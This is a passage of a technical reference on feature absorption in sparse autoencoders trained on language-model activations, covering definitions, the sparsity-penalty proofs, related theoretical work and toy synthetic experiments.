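# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders trained on hierarchical concepts

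## What feature absorption is

Feature absorption is a failure of sparse autoencoders, the small neural networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into parts a person can name. It arises when one concept implies another. A text about India is also about Asia, so a good sparse autoencoder would have a unit for each, and both would respond to the text. Under absorption, only the India unit responds, and it carries the information about both India and Asia. The Asia unit responds to Japan, Vietnam and Mongolia, so it looks like a detector for Asia when inspected, but it stays at zero on India. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the effect.

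### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. The individual numbers, called neurons, are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

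Directions in activation space seem to be a better unit. On this view, the model has a fixed vector for "Asia" and adds some amount of it when the text is about Asia, so the activation is roughly the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separates two assumptions in this view, that concepts combine by addition and that a concept present more strongly contributes a longer vector in the same direction. A concept that the model represents in this way is a feature.

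A layer with 512 neurons has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. When features lie along such directions, the model can read one without picking up the rest. A model with more features than that has to let their directions overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks do this when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. This arrangement is called superposition, and it does limited harm because few sparse features are present at once. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate stage in which directions already overlap but the network still does not represent some features at all.

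To undo superposition, researchers look for a dictionary, which is a set of more directions than there are neurons, such that a few of them add up to any given activation. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Recovering the amounts of thousands of entries from 512 numbers generally has no unique answer. The method requires sparsity because the problem becomes feasible only when nearly all the amounts must be zero.

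A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, write the standard form as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $h$ is a much longer list of nonnegative numbers, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. The encoder ($W_E$ and $b_E$) computes $h$ from $x$, and the decoder ($W_D$ and $b_D$) computes $\hat{x}$ from $h$. Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one latent. Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of $W_E$), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_D$), which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The training loss $\mathcal{L}$ has a term for reconstruction error and a term for the total amount of activation, and $\lambda$ sets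 their relative weight. Decoder directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the second term by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder directions to match.

Bricken and colleagues, like much of the early literature, use "feature" both for these units and for the concepts they are supposed to track. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) use "latent" for a learned encoder-decoder pair and "feature" for a property of the model that a latent may or may not capture. Absorption is a mismatch between latents and features, so it is hard to describe without this distinction.

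An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing SAEs at L0 values between 20 and 200. At these values, an SAE with 65,000 latents has well over 99% of them at zero on a typical token.

SAEs keep L0 low in several ways. The standard SAE uses a ReLU to set negative values to zero and adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda\|h\|_1$, proportional to the sum of the activations. Training therefore turns a latent off wherever it would reduce the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input. BatchTopK keeps the $k \times B$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so a complicated input can use more than $k$ latents and a simple one fewer. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes any value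 below it and passes larger values unchanged. Its training loss also penalizes the number of active latents.

None of these mechanisms tests whether a latent is meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could in principle reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having one latent for each possible activation. Its loss would be very low, but it would not show how the model organises its concepts.

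### Parent, child and the exception

Two features form a hierarchy when one of them never occurs without the other. The more specific feature (India) is the child, and the more general one (Asia) is the parent, which can also occur without the child. Karvonen and colleagues use this pair, along with pig and mammal, and red and colour.

The table follows the two features through three texts, leaving out everything else that the texts contain.

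| Text about | Features present | Latents that fire, desired pair | Latents that fire, learned pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Asia | "Asia" | "Asia except India" |
| India | Asia, India | "Asia" and "India" | "India plus Asia" |
| France | neither | none | none |

In the desired pair, each latent's decoder direction matches one feature's direction, so both latents must be active on a text about India. In the learned pair, the India latent's decoder direction is a mixture of the India and Asia directions. It supplies both by itself, so the Asia latent can stay at zero. One fewer latent is then active on every text about India, and Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the loss for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty.

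This exception is possible because the Asia latent's encoder and decoder directions are separate weights. The encoder direction can point towards Asia and away from India, which makes the latent's activation zero on a text about India. The decoder direction can still represent only Asia.

Absorption doesn't change the reconstruction, since $\hat{x}$ contains the same two directions either way, but it does change what the latents mean. Bricken and colleagues list three things that make a decomposition useful: people can interpret when each unit is active, they can interpret its downstream effects, and the units together account for much of what the network does. Absorption preserves the third but undermines the first two. "Asia" no longer accurately describes when the first latent fires, and the second latent now has effects that belong to Asia in general. Someone tracing how the model answers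 questions about continents would need the Asia latent and every country latent that had absorbed part of it, without a list of which ones had.

The exceptions also need not form a recognizable category such as a country. Karvonen and colleagues describe latents that fire on, say, 95% of the tokens beginning with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. A person who knew that a latent meant "Asia except India" could work around the exception, but finding an arbitrary 5% takes labelled data.

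In partial absorption, the parent's latent still fires on the child's inputs, but only weakly, and the child's latent makes up the difference. Karvonen and colleagues often found this pattern, and also found cases in which several latents together made up the difference. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish hard absorption from a continuous, soft form in SAEs trained on visual data.

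Some definitions are looser. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats concepts as sets of inputs and counts absorption whenever the parent's latent fails to fire on some part of the child's set. Chanin and colleagues also require another latent to have taken over the parent's direction. The looser definition therefore includes cases where the parent's latent fails to fire only because its threshold is too high, or because the SAE has not captured the parent on those inputs at all.

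Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" in *HiPACE* for a different process, in which a parent such as fruit and its children apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared direction. They calculate how strong the sparsity penalty has to be before this gives a lower loss than keeping the children separate. Because the specific latents disappear into the general one in this process, while the specific latent grows in the India case, a result about one does not apply to the other.

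### How absorption differs from feature splitting

Researchers already knew about feature splitting, in which one general latent in a narrow SAE becomes several more specific latents in a wider one. A latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry, and a latent for words starting with L may split into one for uppercase L and one for lowercase l. Each new latent has an accurate description, and together they cover the same cases as the old one. Researchers disagree about whether the general or the specific latents are closer to the features the model actually uses, but both sets are interpretable.

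Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish splitting from absorption precisely, using an idealised model of each. In their model of splitting, the inputs fall into groups that do not overlap. Each new latent fires on its own group, exactly as strongly as the old latent did there, and has the same decoder direction as the old latent. In their model of absorption, the first SAE has separate latents for a general and a specific feature. In the second SAE, the general latent is off wherever the specific feature is active, and a single latent writes both features' contributions there.

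They then match the two dictionaries by energy, the average squared activation of a latent. A share $1-\varphi$ of the general latent's energy in the first SAE is matched to its surviving counterpart, and a share $\varphi$ to the absorbing latent. If texts about India made up a fifth of the Asia latent's energy, $\varphi$ would be 0.2. The result holds for these four latents in isolation and assumes that the two original activations keep a fixed ratio wherever both occur. In a full dictionary, every other latent also competes in the matching, so $\varphi$ is better treated as a definition of how much the SAE has absorbed than as a quantity that can be measured directly in a real one.

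### Probes, ablations and error counts

To say that the Asia latent wrongly misses India, researchers have to know that the model represented Asia on that input. They usually check this with a probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. The probe learns one vector, the probe direction, and classifies an input by how far its activation extends along that vector. If a probe for Asia recognises texts about India, the information was in the activations even though the latent did not fire. A $k$-sparse probe is a linear classifier that reads only $k$ latents of the SAE, so with $k=1$ it tests how well the best single latent detects the concept.

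Success with a probe does not establish that the model uses the information. For that, researchers turn to ablation: they set one latent's activation to zero and compare the model's output before and after. Writing $F$ for the rest of the model, $h_j$ for the latent's activation and $d_j$ for its decoder direction, the ablation effect is

$$F(x - h_j d_j) - F(x)$$

On a text about India, ablating the Asia latent in the learned pair has no effect because its activation is already zero. Ablating the India latent removes both India and Asia, so even outputs that depend only on the continent change.

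Precision and recall quantify the misses. Suppose that 100 texts in a collection are about Asia, 20 of them about India, and that the Asia latent fires on 80 texts, 76 of which are about Asia. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, 76 out of 80, or 0.95. Recall is the share of Asia texts that the latent catches, 76 out of 100, or 0.76. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, here about 0.84. Someone who looks only at texts on which the latent fires can measure its precision but won't see the 24 Asia texts it misses, 20 of which are about India.

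These figures also show a weakness in how splitting is distinguished from absorption. Chanin and colleagues, and later Karvonen and colleagues, detect splitting by adding one more latent to the sparse probe. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as a legitimate split. In the example, adding the India latent would recover the 20 missing texts and raise F1 to 0.96. The rule would therefore count India as splitting, even though the Asia latent misses those texts. The cases still counted as absorption are mostly small exceptions, each too minor to raise F1 past the threshold.

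### Where the idea came from

Before September 2024, several studies had reported that SAE latents had poor recall, but there was no settled explanation. One of these was Anthropic's July 2024 update. Its researchers could easily check a latent's precision, which they call specificity, by reading the texts on which it fires. To check recall, which they call sensitivity, they had to find the texts on which it should fire. They had a version of Claude, the company's language model, rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for relevance to a few concepts, and then looked at the high-scoring snippets.

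The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire on most of these passages. One passage described axons that fail to grow through scar tissue in the central nervous system. Claude rated it 10 for neuroscience, but the brain science latent did not fire on any of its tokens. The researchers found other latents that covered some of the missing cases and suggested that families of latents might represent a topic together, but they could not explain every clear case this way. They left open whether the dictionary lacked some of what the model had learned.

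Broad topics make it hard to tell why a latent misses a passage. A latent that seems to represent "brain science" but misses a passage on axons may have represented something narrower all along. Chanin and colleagues studied a clearly defined concept, the first letter of a word, and showed that some misses happened because another, more specific latent represented the letter instead. Their paper was last revised in November 2025 and was an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference.

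## Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

An example with only two features shows why training favours absorption. In an appendix to *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues describe a family of SAEs that ranges from no absorption to full absorption. Every SAE in the family reconstructs its inputs perfectly, but the L1 penalty falls steadily as absorption increases.

### The proof for one parent and one child

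Let $f_1$ be the direction of a parent feature, such as Asia, and $f_2$ the direction of its child, such as India. Both are unit vectors, and they are orthogonal. A feature that is present always contributes its vector at strength 1, and the child never occurs without the parent, so an activation $x$ can only be $0$, $f_1$ or $f_1 + f_2$. Let $p_{00}$, $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$ be the probabilities of these three activations, where the first digit is 1 if the parent is present and the second is 1 if the child is present.

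The SAE has one latent per feature and no bias terms. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets its encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$:

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

At $\delta = 0$ each latent reads and writes a single feature. At $\delta = 1$ the parent's latent fires for Asia except when India is present, and the child's latent writes both the India and Asia features.

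| Activation $x$ | Probability | $h_1$ (parent's latent) | $h_2$ (child's latent) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | $p_{00}$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $f_1$ | $p_{10}$ | $1$ | $0$ | $f_1$ |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | $p_{11}$ | $1 - \delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$ |

Only the last row involves $\delta$. There, the parent's latent computes $(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta$, so it writes too little of $f_1$. The child's latent fires at 1 and writes $f_2$ plus the missing $\delta f_1$, so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$.

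The L1 cost is the sum of the two activations, averaged over the three cases:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|_1 = p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

The sparsity penalty's derivative with respect to $\delta$ is $-p_{11}$, so more absorption lowers the penalty if the child ever occurs. The reconstruction error stays at zero, so no term in the loss opposes absorption. This holds for any positive $\lambda$.

Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, as in Chanin and colleagues' main toy experiment. Then $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The sparsity penalty is $0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 = 0.30$ without absorption and $0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$ with full absorption. Absorption therefore lowers the penalty by a sixth, but the parent's latent stops firing on a fifth of the inputs where the parent is present, so its recall drops from 1 to 0.80.

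Chanin and colleagues stop there. The calculations in the rest of this section are this reference's own wherever the text names no source.

### Decoder directions of length 1

The direction $d_2$ in the proof has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, but SAE training normally holds every decoder direction at length 1. The proof therefore overstates the reward, because a longer decoder direction lets the child's latent write more for the same activation. To correct this, divide $d_2$ by $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ and multiply $e_2$ by the same number. The reconstruction doesn't change, but $h_2$ rises to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the cost on a parent-plus-child input becomes

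$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This is 2 at $\delta = 0$, 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. It keeps falling as $\delta$ increases, but more slowly. In the example, the total penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.271 instead of 0.25, which is about 59% of the original reduction.

Length-1 decoders also make a stronger result available. The sum of several vectors is never longer than their lengths added up, so the activations on any input must total at least $\|\hat{x}\|$, the length of the reconstruction. In an SAE without a decoder bias, the loss on an input $x$ is then at least

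$$\min_v \; \|x - v\|_2^2 + \lambda \|v\|_2$$

whatever its weights and however many latents it has. The best $v$ points the same way as $x$ and is shorter by $\lambda/2$ (for $\lambda$ below 2 in this example). An SAE reaches this floor only if every latent that fires on $x$ has a decoder direction exactly parallel to $x$.

The fully absorbed pair reaches the floor on every input. One latent points along $f_1$, the other points along $f_1 + f_2$, and an encoder bias of $-\lambda/2$ shortens the reconstruction by the required amount. The desired pair does not reach the floor because it builds $f_1 + f_2$ from two directions at right angles. For these two features alone, full absorption therefore has the lowest loss of any such SAE, including those outside the family that Chanin and colleagues chose.

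The hierarchy matters because it limits the directions in which activations can lie. Two independent features produce activations in three directions, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$, and two latents cannot match all three. If $f_2$ is a child of $f_1$, it never occurs alone, so only $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ remain and each latent can match one of them.

### A penalty on the number of active latents

A pure L0 penalty counts active latents and ignores the size of their activations. On a parent-plus-child input, the parent's latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and counts as one active latent whether that value is 0.9 or 0.01. The average number of active latents is therefore $2p_{11} + p_{10}$ for every $\delta$ below 1 and drops to $p_{11} + p_{10}$ only at $\delta = 1$. In the example these are again 0.30 and 0.25. The best solution is the same as under L1, but partial absorption doesn't lower the L0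 penalty, so the penalty gives no slope for training to follow towards that solution.

The threshold of a JumpReLU SAE moves the step in the penalty and gives training a gradient to follow. If the threshold is $\theta$, the parent's latent turns off as soon as $1 - \delta$ falls to $\theta$. The reconstruction then lacks $(1-\delta) f_1$, a squared error of at most $\theta^2$, and the reconstruction term alone pushes $d_2$ to take on the rest of $f_1$. Training also replaces the sharp step in the penalty with a smoothed one, which puts some pressure on a latent already close to its threshold but none on a latent far above it.

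### A child that sometimes occurs alone

Strict implication holds for spelling, since "short" always starts with S. It is less certain for other concepts. A model may represent a cricket team as Indian without representing Asia at all. Let $p_{01}$ be the probability of the activation $f_2$ alone. The child's latent fires at 1 and writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$, the parent's latent cannot fire at a negative value to cancel the surplus, and the squared error is $\delta^2$. The terms of the loss that depend on $\delta$ are now

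$$p_{01}\,\delta^2 - \lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best amount of absorption within the family:

$$\delta^* = \min\left(1, \; \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, p_{01}}\right)$$

If a child concept is present on 5% of inputs and its parent is absent on one in twenty of those, then $p_{11} = 0.0475$ and $p_{01} = 0.0025$. The best $\delta$ is 0.95 at $\lambda = 0.1$, which is close to full absorption, and 0.095 at $\lambda = 0.01$. With length-1 decoders, the same calculation gives about 0.50 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 0.086 at $\lambda = 0.01$.

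The strength of the penalty, which made no difference in the strict case, now decides how much absorption pays. Under a pure L0 penalty the outcome is all or nothing. Partial absorption adds error and saves nothing, so full absorption wins if $\lambda$ exceeds $p_{01}/p_{11}$, here 0.053, and no absorption wins otherwise. (For the reverse process, in which the parent's direction replaces the children, Zhang and colleagues put the critical penalty at $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, with $k$ active children whose specific parts have size $\alpha$.)

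The formula does not predict how much absorption training actually produces. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on exactly this case, and its parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when the child was present, so $\delta$ was about a third. If they kept the L1 coefficient of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ from their main experiment, the best $\delta$ would be about 0.0003. Either training did not reach the optimum, which would mean that absorption can exceed what the loss rewards, or their code scales the coefficient differently from the loss written here.

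### TopK and a fixed budget of active latents

Absorption pays in a TopK SAE even without an L1 penalty, because it fits more features under the limit of $k$ active latents.

Take an activation $f_1 + f_2 + f_3$, where $f_3$ is an unrelated feature, and let $k = 2$. Without absorption, the SAE needs three latents but can use only two, so it leaves out one feature and has a squared error of 1. With full absorption, the child's latent reconstructs $f_1 + f_2$, so the other latent can represent $f_3$ and the error is zero.

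Partial absorption also reduces the loss here, unlike under a pure L0 penalty. The parent's latent fires at $1 - \delta$, which makes it the weakest of the three, so TopK drops it. The child's latent supplies $\delta f_1$, leaving an error of $(1-\delta)^2$. This error falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so training has a gradient toward absorption from the start.

A BatchTopK SAE limits the average number of active latents per input to $k$. Chanin and colleagues trained one with $k = 2$ on twelve features and found clear absorption. The parent feature was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of all inputs. The average number of features present was therefore $0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14$, slightly more than $k$. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the parent's latent no longer fires on the 24% of inputs that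 contain both, and the average number of active latents falls to 1.90, which is within the limit.

If the budget had been 3 in that experiment, an SAE with one latent per feature would also have stayed within it. Every $\delta$ reconstructs these inputs perfectly, so the loss would not have distinguished the two solutions. The incentive for absorption in a TopK SAE therefore comes from a $k$ that is too small for the number of features present, whereas an L1 penalty rewards absorption at any sparsity level.

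### Why a wider dictionary has more absorption

Absorption can occur only if the SAE has a latent for the child concept. A narrow dictionary may have a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", since a rare word contributes little to the average reconstruction error. The S latent then correctly fires on "short", and the SAE fails to reconstruct whatever is specific to that word. As the dictionary grows, it gains latents for rarer words, and each can absorb the parent's direction on the inputs where it fires.

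The effect adds up. Suppose that the parent is present on 25% of inputs and has several children that never occur together, each present on 5%. With $n$ such children in the dictionary, the L1 cost in the proof's terms is $0.25 + 0.05n$ without absorption and 0.25 with it. The parent's latent loses a fifth of its cases to each child:

| Children with their own latent | Cost without absorption | Cost with full absorption | Recall of the parent's latent |
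|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the last row, the children cover the parent completely, so the parent's latent never fires and training can use it for something else. The result looks like ordinary feature splitting, except that each child's latent also writes the parent's direction. On this account, absorption is an intermediate stage in the replacement of one general latent by many specific ones. Consistent with this, Chanin and colleagues found higher absorption rates in wider SAEs and in sparser ones.

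Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the limiting case of a dictionary with an L1 penalty and so many entries that width no longer constrains it. He finds that the best dictionary has an entry for each separate direction in the data. This agrees with the floor calculated above, which an SAE reaches only if it has a latent parallel to every activation. His argument that the problem is well behaved in this limit requires at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ data points, which no real SAE has, so the result describes a tendency.

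A shortage of latents does not force the parent out. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* gives a lower bound of $(k_c!\,|\mathcal{C}|)^{1/k_c}$ on the width of a dictionary in which each of $|\mathcal{C}|$ concepts corresponds to its own combination of at most $k_c$ latents, assuming the width is much larger than $k_c$. For a million concepts, the bound is a million latents if each concept needs its own latent, but only about 1,400 if pairs of latents can represent concepts.

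But using pairs requires both latents to fire together, which a sparsity penalty discourages. The same paper notes that a TopK SAE cannot represent a concept with more than $k$ latents at once, however wide the SAE is. Its results concern which sets of inputs some choice of weights could pick out, not what training finds.

A single latent can pick out a concept if and only if a flat boundary separates the concept's activations from all the others. In the proof's setting, a flat boundary can separate "Asia" ($f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$) from $0$, and another can separate "Asia except India" ($f_1$) from $0$ and $f_1 + f_2$. So a single latent can represent either concept, and the sparsity penalty determines which latent has the lower loss.

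### Angles and strengths

Real features do not meet the proof's conditions. In superposition they overlap, and their strengths vary from one text to the next.

The proof holds for any parent and child features $f_1$ and $f_2$ that are not parallel, because there are then vectors $g_1$ and $g_2$ such that $g_1$ reads only $f_1$ and $g_2$ reads only $f_2$. Every step still works with $g_1 - \delta g_2$ and $g_2$ as the encoder directions. When decoder directions have length 1, the reward for absorption shrinks as the features become more aligned. If the cosine between them is $c$, full absorption saves $2 - \sqrt{2 + 2c}$ on each input that contains both parent and child, which is 0.59 at a right angle and 0.27 at $c = 0.5$.

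Overlap with thousands of other features is harder to handle. Chanin and colleagues assume that the remaining latents reconstruct their own features perfectly and never respond to the pair. A real SAE must use thresholds to suppress interference from superposition, and those thresholds also affect weak activations of the parent's latent, an effect the proof does not cover.

Variation in the parent's strength has a more visible effect. Suppose the parent contributes $a f_1$ on the child's inputs, where $a$ varies. The parent's latent now fires at $\max(a - \delta, 0)$. The reconstruction is still perfect when $a \ge \delta$, but when $a < \delta$ the child's latent writes too much of $f_1$ and nothing can subtract the excess. The best $\delta$ is therefore near the lower end of the range of $a$, so absorption is partial and the parent's latent still fires weakly on inputs where $a$ is larger.

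Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data of this kind, and its activations fit the formula with $\delta = 0.78$. At parent strengths of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75, the parent's latent had activations of 0.22, 0.12 and 0. The child's latent fired at about 1.27, which matches $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2}$. Training thus seems to find weights in the chosen family, at least in a four-feature problem.

### What an optimal dictionary cannot contain

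Dorrell gives the strongest extension of the proof, without choosing a family of weights or assuming anything about how the data arise. He takes the L1 loss with length-1 decoder directions and uses the best activations for each input, unrestricted by an encoder. He then derives a condition that every local optimum must satisfy.

To state it, take one latent and look only at the inputs on which it is off. For each other latent, subtract its average activation and divide by the size of its lowest value after the subtraction. A latent that is off then scores $-1$, and one that is firing above its average scores more than 0. For a pair of latents, the condition requires that

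$$-\cos\theta_{12}$$

where $\theta_{12}$ is the angle between their decoder directions, lies between the lowest and highest scores that one latent takes while the other is off. For a whole dictionary, the list of negated cosines has to be a weighted average of the lists of scores.

In the desired pair, whenever the Asia latent is off, the India latent is off too, so its score is always $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta_{12} = 1$, meaning that both latents write the same direction, which rules out separate directions for Asia and India. The same holds for every $\delta$ below 1 in the proof's family, because there too the child's latent fires only when the parent's latent is also active.

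At $\delta = 1$, however, full absorption passes. The Asia latent is off on the 5% of inputs that contain India, where the India latent scores 19, and the allowed range is $-1$ to 19. In the other direction, the Asia latent scores between $-1$ and 4 while the India latent is off. The cosine between $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ is 0.71, and $-0.71$ lies inside both ranges.

Dorrell's condition strengthens the proof because it does not require right angles or fixed strengths. It also rules out the desired pair as a local optimum, so a training run that reached the pair could still lower its loss through small changes. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so many poor solutions may still satisfy it.

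It also depends on the hierarchy having no exceptions. A single input with India but not Asia gives the India latent a high score while the Asia latent is off, so the desired pair satisfies Dorrell's condition for pairs, however rare that input is. The calculation with $p_{01}$ shows that some absorption can still lower the loss in that case, by changing the activations in a way that the condition does not consider.

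His results on real SAEs suggest that the condition is relevant to training. The SAEs satisfy it on their training data and fail it more the less the data resembles their training data. An ideal optimum would do the same, because which exceptions lower the loss depends on which features occur together in the training text.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

Training should reach the lower-loss solution if it succeeds. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether it does, starting from a theorem in a research agenda by Lionel Levine. Under this theorem, as Plascencia reports it, the optimal dictionary for two features has one direction on the parent and one on the normalised sum of parent and child, which is the fully absorbed pair. The theorem assumes ideal sparse coding, where the activations are the best possible for each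 input.

Plascencia trained L1 SAEs on 256 synthetic features, some of them in parent-child pairs. No merged direction appeared in any of the 200 runs under the prescribed protocol or in a further 3,300 runs with a faster optimiser. No run recovered all the true features either. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of the directions they used matched no feature.

His test counts a direction as merged only if its cosine with each feature is at most 0.90, so it would miss partial absorption with $\delta$ below about 0.48. That gap cannot explain the result, because most directions were far from any single feature. The experiment shows that an optimum computed for two features does not necessarily describe what an SAE with hundreds of them learns. He leaves open whether the difference comes from the encoder, the number of features, the finite data or the path of training.

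Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation of absorption, based on where training can get stuck. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they treat SAEs and related methods as one optimisation problem. They define a partial minimum as a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss, within a region where the same latents fire on the same features. They prove that every achievable way of dividing the features among the latents, with at least one latent covering several features, has a partial minimum with a loss above zero.

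In a hierarchy, if latents can each cover all of one parent's children, then there is provably also an achievable pattern in which one child has left its group and has its own latent. For example, one latent might respond to three dog breeds and another to border collies.

If absorption were a suboptimal local minimum, better optimisation would remove it. One way to optimise better is to restart unused latents, which lowered the loss in one of Tang and colleagues' experiments. If absorption is the optimum, as in the proof, better optimisation would produce more of it. Tang and colleagues' theorem does not show which is true, because their loss contains only reconstruction error and so does not reward using fewer latents.

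Their approximation of that loss also counts only inputs on which exactly one feature is present. A child feature that always occurs with its parent therefore has zero weight, and the calculation leaves out the inputs on which absorption happens. They justify the approximation by requiring features to be so rare that on average at most one is present, whereas SAEs for language models typically have dozens of active latents. Their result shows that training can stop at absorption-like patterns, but it does not add to the sparsity argument.

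*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a similar limitation. It proves that an SAE recovers the true features when they are extremely sparse. It also offers a partial explanation of absorption, remarking that specialised features are easier to recover because they overlap less, but it does not derive this explanation from its theorems.

### When a parent and its child can both survive

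The argument that absorption is avoidable depends on the limit on active latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds each representation from at most $K$ of $M$ true features. Their dictionaries have a hard limit of $K$ active entries per input and no L1 term. Under suitable conditions, the true features are then the only efficient description. Any dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries that describes every input exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them.

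They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins a single word for the two together. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree alone, which takes that word and a second one for "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" take less effort in the end.

The illustration depends on each thing sometimes appearing without the other. If sidewalks never occurred without trees, the words "tree" and "sidewalk-tree" would be enough to describe every scene in one word, and they are the absorbed pair. The uniqueness theorem excludes this case by requiring that, for every set of $K$ features, the strengths vary freely enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. In a set that includes India and leaves out Asia, India's strength is always zero, so a strict hierarchy fails the requirement. Features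 of fixed strength also fail it, since they produce only a finite number of points. The uniqueness theorem and the proof by Chanin and colleagues therefore cannot contradict each other, because no case satisfies the conditions of both.

Peng and colleagues also prove that, as dictionary size grows, dictionaries recover the most common true features first and then add rarer ones, provided that the limit $K$ is right and the loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. With an adjustment, they extend this result to hierarchies, in which a parent is active whenever its child is. A large enough dictionary should then contain both. As the dictionary grows, a parent may disappear when its children's latents replace it, then return at a still larger width.

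They looked for this pattern in SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two text embedding models. On three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species), recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest widths, and in some cases a parent's recovery fell and then rose again.

This result can be consistent with the higher absorption rates that Chanin and colleagues found in wider SAEs, because the two groups measured different things. Peng and colleagues count a feature as recovered if some latent, with a threshold chosen for it, reaches a high enough F1 score. A latent that fails to fire on a few words with the feature can pass that test and still show absorption on those words.

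Their theory also agrees with the TopK calculation above that a budget large enough for all the features present removes the reward for leaving the parent out. Nobody knows how many features are present in a real language model, and the number varies from token to token. In simulations, Peng and colleagues find that $k$ need not match this number exactly, but a $k$ well below it brings back the incentive to absorb.

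## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

In synthetic experiments, researchers choose the features, so they can compare each latent with the feature it should track. They pick a set of directions and how often each one occurs, add up the directions present in each input, and train an SAE on millions of these sums. The calculations in the previous section predict that a child feature that never occurs without its parent will absorb the parent's direction. The experiments test whether training reaches that solution, and whether it still does when the conditions change.

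### Four features and four latents

The main toy model in *A is for Absorption* has four features. Each is a random unit vector in 50 dimensions, at right angles to the other three, so there is no superposition. Feature 0 is present on 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each, always at strength 1. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations, using an L1 coefficient of $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

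They first let all four features occur independently. The SAE recovered all four. Each latent's decoder direction matched one feature, and its encoder direction picked out only that feature.

They then made feature 1 a child of feature 0, so that it occurred only when feature 0 did, and kept its overall rate at 5%. The latent for feature 0 kept the right decoder direction, but its encoder direction gained a negative component along feature 1, so it fired on feature 0 only when feature 1 was absent. The latent for feature 1 still fired on feature 1, but its decoder direction became the sum of both features' directions. The latents for features 2 and 3 were as accurate as before.

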